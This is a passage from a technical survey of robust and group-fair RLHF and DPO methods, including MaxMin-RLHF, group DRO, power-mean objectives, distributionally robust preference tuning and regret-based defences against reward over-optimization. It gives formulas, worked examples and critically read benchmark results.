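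MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for group B than a single reward trained at 10:1, with no loss for group A. But its reward models appear to come from evenly divided users, so a single reward trained at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beats that by 8 points for one group and by 1 to 3 points for the other five. The evaluation had only 50 prompts, so a two-point difference amounts to about one answer. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and judged the answers, so it is unclear how well the method works for real people.

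### Group labels in the prompt

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models and assumes that the groups are known. The method adds the group to the prompt, as a number or a short description, so that the model can give different groups different answers. In the earlier example, the model could learn to write detailed answers for the majority and brief ones for the minority.

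This removes the direct conflict that MaxMin-RLHF resolves by compromise. The groups still compete for the capacity of one model, and the model can still perform badly for a group with little data or preferences that are hard to learn. The method also needs the user's group as an input when the model answers.

Let $x_g$ be the prompt with group $g$ added, and let $D_g$ be that group's comparisons. The objective applies group DRO to the DPO loss:

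$$\min_\pi \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the weight of group $g$. Ramesh and colleagues show why the worst case has to apply to this loss rather than to the later step of maximizing a reward. Because the prompt names the group, an unrestricted policy can treat each group's prompts separately. The policy proportional to $\pi_0(y|x_g)\exp(r(x_g,y)/\beta)$ is then best for every group, so maximizing the worst group's reward gives the same policy as maximizing the average.

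### The alternating update

Training uses a fixed set of $N$ comparisons, of which $N_g$ come from group $g$, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$, its share of the data, and draw one of its comparisons.
2. Apply the exponentiated-gradient update to the weights, using $N\ell/N_g$ as the drawn group's loss and zero for the others, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on that comparison.
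3. Take a gradient step on the comparison, scaled by $N\alpha_g/N_g$ with the new weight.

The factor $N/N_g$ offsets the rarity of small groups. If one group has 900 comparisons and another has 100, ten draws include on average nine from the large group and one from the small group. With a loss of 0.69 on every draw and a step size of 0.01, each draw from the large group adds 0.0077 to the logarithm of that group's weight before rescaling, and the draw from the small group adds 0.069. Both groups gain 0.069 in total, so their weights stay equal. The factor also offsets rarity in the gradients, so their expected sum is $\sum_g \alpha_g \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$ whatever the group sizes.

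Sagawa and colleagues reached the same balance by picking each group equally often. Ramesh and colleagues sample small groups less often and take larger steps when they do. They chose this sampling scheme because it was the most numerically stable of several they compared.

Within a group, the DPO loss gives more weight to comparisons that the model ranks incorrectly. The size of a gradient step depends on the group's weight and on $\sigma(r(y_l)-r(y_w))$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the current model. The second factor is 0.12 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other answer, and 0.88 if it scores it two points lower. Misranked comparisons from groups with high past losses therefore have the most effect.

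### When the method provably converges

The convergence guarantee covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x_g,y))$. The features $\phi$ are the output of a language model without its last layer, and training changes only $\theta$, the parameters of that layer. If the reference model also gives every answer the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to

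$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\theta^\top[\phi(x_g,y_w)-\phi(x_g,y_l)]\big)$$

The normalizing sum is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves logistic regression on feature differences, whose loss is convex in $\theta$, so the game between model and weights has an equilibrium. If $\theta$ and the loss are bounded, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

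Ramesh and colleagues also apply their method to identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. The DPO loss on a comparison keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. IPO instead uses the squared loss $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the log-ratio for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when $h$ is 5, and a larger $h$ raises it. For log-linear policies, the best parameters under any given group weights have a closed-form solution, as in weighted linear regression.

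### Simulated groups and five countries

The first experiments used two simulated groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons. The main baseline was importance sampling, which gives each comparison a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Ramesh and colleagues varied the groups' sizes and the kinds of responses being compared, since comparisons between very different responses are easier to learn from.

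- When only the sizes differed, the worst-group method had the lowest worst-group loss, but importance sampling came close.
- When only the responses differed, importance sampling was identical to ordinary training, because the groups were equally large, and the worst-group method beat both.
- When both differed, the worst-group method had its clearest lead.

The same ranking held for a second measure, the true reward lost by choosing the action the model scores highest. But the groups don't disagree, because the definitions imply that both assign the same true reward to every action. They differ only in the order of their features, which is reversed. Fitting one group requires the parameters (1, 3, 1, 3) and fitting the other requires (3, 1, 3, 1), so a model with only four shared parameters cannot fit both. The experiment therefore tests competition for limited capacity, where the model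 cannot fit all the training data and so the weights keep their effect.

For data on real opinions, the researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They took between 309 and 712 questions from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They first trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to give each country's most popular option. They then trained it with IPO or the worst-group version of IPO, using pairs of the most popular option and another chosen at random.

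Over five runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) on the worst country, and its losses were more even across countries. Ramesh and colleagues report the results in plots. Judging by the plots' scales, the worst-country loss is roughly 1,600 to 2,000 and the accuracy is roughly 70% to 75%, so the gain in accuracy is probably a few points.

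The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, where the model's rankings had been least accurate before this stage of training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these groups were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Correcting for group size would then have moved weight away from Japan, even though it needed more.

The guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because the researchers adjusted all of Gemma's layers rather than just the last one. They also concede that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

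### Group DRO inside PPO

A year earlier, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, had tried group DRO with PPO as a comparison for their own method. They grouped model responses rather than people. They wanted more consistent results across prompts, including kinds not seen in training, because PPO tends to improve quickly on easy prompts and neglect hard ones.

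The method adds a classifier to the critic, the network that predicts returns. The classifier divides responses into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible, and the policy maximizes the overall return minus a penalty for the variance between groups. An adaptive KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model on responses from the higher-return group and allows more exploration on the other group.

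For the comparison, they kept the inferred groups but had the policy maximize the lower of the two groups' returns. They also adapted Just Train Twice by adding a small multiple of the worst group's return to the ordinary objective. All versions used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred each version to ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and the percentage in which it preferred ordinary PPO. The rest were ties.

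| Method | Harmful prompts: win / lose | Helpfulness prompts: win / lose | Summaries: win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice, adapted | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Variance penalty and adaptive KL | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.8 | 34.1 / 17.7 |

Group DRO beat ordinary PPO on all three tasks, though its margin on summaries was only 3 points. The full method of Zheng and colleagues had a larger margin on every task, but part of it came from the adaptive KL penalty. With the variance penalty alone, the margin on harmful prompts was 6.7 points, compared with 9.3 for group DRO. The adapted Just Train Twice, which mixes the average with the worst case, did slightly better than group DRO on every task.

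These win rates measure quality over all prompts rather than for the worst group. They show that group DRO can work inside PPO without lowering average quality, at least when the groups are easy and hard responses, but they don't measure whether it helps people in a minority.

### The case for and against max-min

One argument for max-min is that it ignores each group's share of the annotators. If 80% of annotators prefer detailed answers, that may reflect whom a company hired rather than who uses its model. Splitting one group into five identical groups also leaves the max-min objective unchanged, whereas an equal-weight average over groups would then count those people five times. Another argument is that people in a minority have no reason to accept poor answers just because the majority gains more in total.

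Because the max-min objective ignores group size, it also lets a very small group determine the outcome. Suppose the group that prefers brief answers makes up 1% of users. If the model always writes detailed answers, a random user prefers the answer they get to the alternative 89% of the time. With rewards centred on zero for both groups, the max-min policy writes each kind half the time, and that figure falls to 50%. It rises from 10% to 50% for the minority but falls from 90% to 50% for the other 99% of users.

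Adding the group to the prompt would avoid this loss, and MaxMin-RLHF's results show that majorities lose little when one style of answer can please both groups. But Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimax methods often improve performance for the worst group while lowering it on average or for the best group. These declines should be largest when groups want opposite things and the model cannot tell them apart.

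Groups whose members disagree with each other cause a different problem. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring the group's DPO loss below its starting value of 0.69, so the untuned model already minimizes the worst-group loss. Tuning could lower the loss to 0.33 for another group whose members agree 90% of the time, but this would not reduce the worst-group loss. Training keeps shifting weight toward the evenly split group, whose comparisons push the model in opposite directions.

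Basing the weights on excess loss would reduce this effect, since reference models trained separately on each group would have a loss close to 0.69 for the inconsistent group and 0.33 for the consistent one. But the correction depends on the quality of the reference models, and a model trained on a few hundred comparisons may give a poor estimate for the small groups that the method is supposed to protect.

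MaxMin-RLHF also has a problem because it compares the rewards of different groups directly. Pairwise choices reveal differences between rewards but not their level. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards in the earlier example leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the max-min policy then writes detailed answers 73% of the time instead of 50%. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) sets the level by requiring every reward to have the same average under a chosen baseline policy. The choice of baseline then influences which group counts as the worst off. Group Robust Preference Optimization does not have this problem because the DPO loss uses only differences between rewards.

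The groups may also be wrong. MaxMin-RLHF identified its two simulated groups perfectly, but real annotators may not fall into a few clear clusters, and somebody has to choose the number of clusters. If a minority ends up in a larger cluster, its preferences are averaged away again. Ramesh and colleagues suggest clustering, feature analysis or expert advice when the groups are unknown, but they don't test these options.

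Known group labels can be crude too. The GlobalOpinionQA experiment always treated a country's most popular option as the preferred answer, so it did not distinguish a question on which 51% of Nigerians agreed from one on which 99% did. Training for the worst-off country can still leave large minorities within each country unrepresented.

### Other ways to weigh groups

One compromise is to mix the average with the worst case. Ramesh and colleagues propose the objective

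$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

where the fixed weights $\mu_g$ define the average and $\chi$ lies between 0 and 1. With five groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, every group keeps between 10% and 60% of the total weight. An inconsistent group could then take more than its share but could not stop training for the others. The authors leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

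Xiong and Singh use a family of averages that includes both extremes. For positive rewards $r_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, they define

$$r = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

The power mean equals the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and approaches the lowest reward as $p$ falls toward minus infinity. For rewards of 1 and 4 with equal weights, it is 2.5 at $p = 1$, 2.25 at $p = 0.5$, 1.6 at $p = -1$ and 1 in the limit. A developer can therefore use $p$ to set how much a gain for the worse-off side counts.

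Their method first trains one policy for each objective, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or humour. It then defines a target set containing every combination of rewards whose average $r$ reaches a chosen level $c$, and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's expected reward on each objective.
2. Find the nearest point in the target set, and turn the direction toward it into weights for the objectives.
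3. Combine the trained policies by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight.

The third step requires no further training, so changing $p$ or the weights takes little compute. *MPO* (2025) also treats max-min as a generalization of a fixed weighted sum and proposes combining policies after training.

With several groups of people, each can have its own weights, value of $p$ and target set. Xiong and Singh offer two goals for this case. The "consensus" goal looks for a policy as close as possible to satisfying every group's target. The other minimizes a combined measure of harm, which they call malfare:

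$$\Big(\sum_n \zeta_n\, d_n^{\,2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1$$

where $d_n$ is the distance from the policy's rewards to group $n$'s target set and $\zeta_n$ is the group's weight. Suppose one policy leaves two equally weighted groups at distances of 1 and 3, and another leaves both at 2.3. With $q = 1$, the first policy is better, at 5.0 against 5.3. With $q = 2$, the second is better, at 5.3 against 6.4. The weights $\zeta_n$ can reflect group size, so a small group need not count as much as a large one.

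In tests with a 7B Llama 2 model, neither the projection method nor max-min RLHF was consistently better. For harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two rewards was 1.10 with the projection method and 1.15 with max-min. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.03 with the projection method and −0.14 with max-min. The consensus version came closer to the joint target than a variant of max-min in seven of ten settings with two groups. Formulas defined the groups in all ten settings, so the experiments measure how well each method reaches a stated compromise but not whether people would accept it.

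## RLHF that guards against shifted prompts and wrong rewards

Group methods for preference tuning need groups that are named or that an algorithm can infer. A developer may instead expect future prompts to differ from the training prompts without knowing how. For this situation, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, take the worst case over all distributions close to the training data. Other methods use a similar set of nearby distributions to guard against changed preferences or mistakes in the learned reward.

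### A total-variation ball around the preference data

Mandal and colleagues mainly measure closeness by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. If coding prompts rise from 5% to 20% of the data and all other prompts shrink in proportion, the distance is 0.15. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $D$ within a radius $\rho$ of the training distribution $D_0$.

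RLHF has two stages, and the method changes both. The reward model $r$ minimizes its worst-case loss on comparisons, and the policy then maximizes its worst-case score under the resulting reward $\hat r$:

$$\min_r \max_{D:\,d(D,D_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\max_\pi \min_{D:\,d(D,D_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

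Reward training puts extra weight on comparisons that the model ranks incorrectly, and policy training puts it on prompts where the policy's answers score poorly after the KL penalty. Robust DPO has only one stage and applies the first formula's worst case to the DPO loss.

The policy stage shares two weaknesses with worst-group tuning. First, preference data do not determine how reward levels compare across prompts, so the choice of the worst prompts is partly arbitrary. Second, the weights matter only because one network has to handle all prompts.

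### Worst-case weights in a minibatch

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of $n$ examples and compute the loss on each. In policy training, the model first writes an answer to every prompt.
2. Find the weights that maximize the weighted loss while staying within total variation $\rho$ of equal weights.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Mandal and colleagues solve the second step with a general-purpose optimizer, but the solution simply moves a total weight of $\rho$ from the examples with the lowest losses to the example with the highest loss.

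In the reward-model runs, each processor handled 16 comparisons at a time. In a batch of that size, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.0625. At a radius of 0.2, the worst comparison's weight rises to 0.2625, the three easiest fall to zero, the fourth easiest falls to 0.05, and the other eleven stay the same. At a radius of 1, the worst comparison has all the weight and the model learns nothing from the other 15.

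Unlike CVaR, a total-variation ball doesn't cap how much the weight of a single example can grow. Suppose one comparison out of 400,000 has a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. At a radius of 0.2, the worst-case loss over the full dataset is about 0.68, because that one comparison receives a fifth of the weight. Almost every batch misses that comparison and gives a worst-case estimate of 0.1.

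For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence by bounding this batch error by a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. This bound cannot hold when extreme losses are arbitrarily rare, so the guarantee is more convincing when high losses are fairly common. In practice, missing a rare extreme loss may help, since it could come from a labelling error.

The theory for the policy stage covers log-linear policies and natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The experiments use PPO instead and multiply its advantages by the worst-case weights.

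### Results inside and outside the training data

Mandal and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They used 400,000 comparisons for the reward models and DPO, and 5,000 examples for PPO. The main outside test for reward models was RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. A radius of zero means ordinary training.

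| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At the best radius, the average score rose by 0.6 points, and the standard errors of the two averages compared were 0.4 and 0.5. Reasoning scores rose by 4.6 points, while scores on hard chat questions fell by 2.5. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robustness should help with reasoning. Large radii made training unreliable. At a radius of 1.0, one run averaged 73.4%, while the five-run mean was 46.4%.

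The result did not carry over to the larger model. Mistral's ordinary reward model averaged 79.3%, and the best robust one reached 78.8%.

The tests of the tuned policies check whether the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Unified-Feedback's test set measures performance inside the training distribution. Two other sets measure performance outside it: HHH-Alignment, which concerns helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn chat questions. The scores are again five-run averages for Gemma, in percent.

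| Method | Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| PPO | 0.8 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| DPO | 0 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best evidence for the method comes from DPO. In a single run on Mistral, a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy from 69.5% to 71.5% on Unified-Feedback, from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH-Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench. But Unified-Feedback involves no shift, so a defence against shift should not be expected to help there. Part of the gain may come from training more on comparisons that the model still gets wrong.

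The PPO gains are small on Gemma and hard to interpret on Mistral. Mistral scored 31% to 42% on the three tests after ordinary PPO and 48% to 58% after the robust version. Guessing should give 50%, so the gain may mostly reflect a failed baseline.

Many of the other comparisons use a single run, where random variation can be as large as the reported gains. For example, two ordinary reward models in the paper, trained on the same filtered data, differ by 1.2 points on Unified-Feedback and 2.2 on MT-Bench.

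### Two versions of DPO for shifting preferences

People's preferences can also change even if their prompts stay the same. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, place a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, answer pairs and preference labels. They develop one version of DPO with a Wasserstein ball and another with a KL ball.

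The Wasserstein version allows small changes to the examples themselves. If example $i$ moves by a distance $d_i$, its loss rises by about $g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the example. When the mean of $d_i^2$ may not exceed $\rho^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average rise to $\rho$ times the root mean square of the $g_i$. The training loss is therefore

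$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_0\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}$$

where $z_i$ is an example and $\rho_0$ is a tunable constant. The theorem behind this approximation lets the radius shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows, so it offers little assurance about large shifts. Text is also discrete, which means that the gradient needs a continuous representation of the input, such as word vectors.

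The KL version leaves the examples unchanged and gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. These are softmax weights with inverse temperature $1/\tau$, applied to single comparisons instead of groups. If two comparisons have losses of 0.6 and 0.7, the second gets 1.1 times the weight of the first at $\tau = 1$, 2.7 times at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 500 million times at $\tau = 0.005$.

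In a test with GPT-2, the preference labels came from a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear, as scored by an emotion classifier. The researchers evaluated the tuned models on rewards with increasing shares of anger. DPO did well near the training mixture but got much worse as the share of anger grew. Both robust versions stayed stable and beat DPO when the mixture shifted.

In another test, Xu and colleagues used a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and coherence separately. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of these qualities and evaluated it on five measures, some of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. The reward model supplied the preferences and judged the answers, so the shift was between its scores rather than between groups of people.

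The largest models were tested on general benchmarks after tuning on preferences from the same reward model. The table shows some of the results as fractions of the maximum score. IFEval tests instruction following, MATH competition mathematics, and MUSR multi-step reasoning.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
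| Llama-3.2-3B | Wasserstein, $\rho_0 = 0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The KL version improved instruction following and mathematics considerably, but on the 8B model it lost 10 points on MUSR. Limited compute ruled out testing the Wasserstein version at that size. DPO's mathematics score fell from 0.08 on the 3B model to 0.03 on the 8B model, which suggests that ordinary tuning had damaged the larger model or the format of its answers. The KL version may have avoided that damage, but such a benefit, though useful, is different from adapting to new preferences.

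### Token-level rewards, answer-level weights

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) is a form of PPO that rewards each token of an answer. It first trains a separate model with DPO. It then gives a token more reward if the DPO model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does, and subtracts a penalty when the model being trained moves away from the reference model. The last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole answer.

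*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) adds a worst case to this procedure. The method averages the PPO losses over the tokens of answer $i$ to get a loss $L_i$, then takes the worst case over weights on the $n$ answers in the minibatch. Despite the method's name, the weights apply to whole answers rather than to individual tokens.

With a KL ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is

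$$\min_{\eta>0}\left\{\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\eta L_i}\right)+\frac{\rho}{\eta}\right\}$$

and the weights are a softmax of the losses at the best $\eta$. Xu and colleagues fix the temperature, so the distance between their weights and equal weights varies with the losses. Jin and colleagues fix the radius and solve for the temperature in every batch.

With a chi-square ball, they bound the worst-case loss from above by the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation. For losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.173. At a radius of $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 0.255, and the weight of the last answer rises from 0.25 to 0.39. The bound is exact when it implies no negative weights, as in this example.

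In PPO, a high loss mostly means an answer did worse than the critic predicted, so a failed answer to an easy problem can get more weight than a failed answer to a hard one. Both formulas increase the weight of high-loss answers, although Jin and colleagues describe the robust term as "down-weighting or penalizing high-loss outliers".

They tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct and tested it on other benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and three of the other benchmarks vary its prompt format, wording or language. The table shows accuracy in percent.

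| Benchmark | DPO | RTO | KL version | Chi-square version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.9 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| MathQA | 44.5 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | 76.4 | 74.4 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| GSM-Plus, with distractors | 54.6 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| GSM8K in German | 62.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The paper highlights a 9.17% improvement on GSM8K, which is relative to RTO's accuracy and equals 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers trained on GSM8K itself, RTO reached 80.2% and the robust versions 80.1% and 79.8%, so robustness barely lowered accuracy. Adding the same weights to ordinary PPO raised its GSM8K accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.8%.

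The worst-case weights probably do not explain the gains. At a chi-square radius of 0.001, an answer whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets only about 3% more weight than normal, so training should be almost the same as RTO, which corresponds to a radius of zero. Yet GSM8K accuracy at that radius was already 78.5%, more than 5 points above RTO. For the KL version, accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.5% as the radius rose from 0.001 to 0.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that the radius needs little tuning, but a jump followed by a plateau could also come from some other difference between the runs.

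### Regret when the learned reward is wrong

A reward model can be wrong even when prompts and preferences stay the same. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as a policy moves further from the initial model, the learned reward keeps rising while a more reliable "gold" reward rises and then falls. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) addresses this over-optimization with an ambiguity set over rewards.

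The Wasserstein ball contains distributions of rewards because users may value the same answer differently. A policy's expected reward depends only on each answer's mean reward, so the ball reduces to a limit on the errors in the learned rewards. For each prompt, the absolute errors summed over all possible answers can be at most $\delta$.

Wang and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the reward of the best policy for the true rewards minus the reward of the chosen policy. Ordinary DRO would instead maximize the worst-case value, the lowest expected reward that any allowed error can produce.

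Suppose answer A has a learned reward of 1, answer B has a learned reward of 0, and the budget is 2. The policy writes A with probability $p$. An adversary can minimize the policy's value by subtracting 2 from the reward of the more likely answer, or maximize its regret by adding 2 to the reward of one of the answers.

| Share of A | Worst-case value | Regret if A is worth 3 | Regret if B is worth 2 | Worst-case regret |
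|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maximizing the worst-case value gives an even split, even though A has the higher learned reward. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives A a share of 75%. An even split has a high worst-case regret because A's true reward could be higher than its learned reward, and the policy would then write A too rarely.

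For two answers whose learned rewards differ by $g$, the regret-minimizing share of the better answer is 100% if the budget is at most $g$, and otherwise

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2\delta}$$

The share falls gradually as the budget grows. Under worst-case value, it jumps from 100% to 50% as soon as the budget exceeds $g$.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all answers correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy. This advantage depends on the ranking, because if the true rewards in the example are 0 for A and 1 for B, the regret policy earns 0.25 and the even split earns 0.5.

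A language model has too many possible answers for this problem to be solved directly, so the method changes the rewards in GRPO. Each sampled answer gets a bonus that grows with $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$, where $\hat r_i$ is its learned reward and $\pi_i$ its probability under the policy. Answers with a high learned reward and a low probability therefore gain the most. The best version spreads the bonus over the sampled answers with a softmax and raises the budget as the policy moves away from the initial model. A simpler version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer.

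The experiments tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, against a learned reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model as the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's highest gold reward during training and the learned reward at that point, both as gains over the initial model.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at the peak |
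|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Mean of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, simple bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, softmax bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Worst-case value did worse than no protection. Regret did better, but only the full version beat GRPO. Peak reward also assumes the developer knows when to stop, and all the methods can get worse once the policy moves too far. The gold evaluator is another reward model from the same family, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

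### Choosing the radius

Researchers cannot tell from the training data how far future data will shift, so most of these studies try several radii and report which works best. Mandal and colleagues got their best results with a radius of 0.2 for reward models, 0.1 for PPO and between 0.4 and 0.8 for DPO. They compared the radii on the same outside tests they used to measure success, so their best result looks somewhat better than a developer could expect on a new shift.

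A radius that works for one task can be useless for another. Xu and colleagues used a Wasserstein constant of 50 to 100 for the emotion test and 0.005 to 0.01 for the general benchmarks. A total variation radius is easier to interpret, but it is still hard to set from an expected change. A radius of 0.15 covers the rise in coding prompts from 5% to 20%, but it also covers a distribution where a single comparison makes up 15% of the data. Training optimizes for whichever distribution has the higher loss, which is usually the one concentrated on a single comparison.

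Wang and colleagues start from a measurement instead. They score answers to a small set of prompts with both the learned reward and the gold reward, and use the average disagreement as an initial budget. During training, they add a multiple of the KL divergence from the initial model. The reason is an inequality that holds for any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

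Here $h$ is the size of the reward error on an answer. The last term depends only on the initial model, so the bound on the error grows with the KL divergence. The bound's constants are unknown, and the researchers still tune the multiple with the gold reward model.

Too large a radius hurts performance even when nothing shifts. In single runs on Unified-Feedback, a Gemma reward model's accuracy was 76.5% with ordinary training, 76.4% at a radius of 0.2 and 75.4% at 1.0. In the two-answer example, if the learned rewards are exactly right, always writing A earns 1, while the regret policy earns 0.75 and the value policy 0.5. Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.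 Whether a better analysis could close this gap is an open question.

### Shifts outside the ball

Reweighting cannot add examples that the training data lack, so if all the training problems are in English, the German version of GSM8K lies outside the KL and chi-square balls at any radius. The same applies to new prompts in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Gains on these tests depend on how well the network generalizes from the reweighted data, which the worst-case guarantee does not cover.

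Reweighting preferences has the same limit. The emotion test drew its labels at random from a mixture that already included some anger, so the training data probably contained comparisons that favoured angrier text, and the KL version could give them more weight. If every annotator had preferred the more fearful text, there would have been no labels based on anger to reweight.

A Wasserstein ball includes unseen examples, but only those that are close under the chosen distance. Adding "not" to a prompt may barely change its word vectors but reverse which answer people want, while a faithful translation may change them a lot. Mandal and colleagues suggest looking for distances designed for text.

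The ball over rewards can also miss a common kind of error. If a reward model overrates each of 1,000 long answers to a prompt by 0.5, the errors add up to 500. A budget of 2 covers only four of these errors. A budget large enough to cover them all would push the policy toward writing every possible answer equally often.

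## Reasoning models trained on several tasks at once

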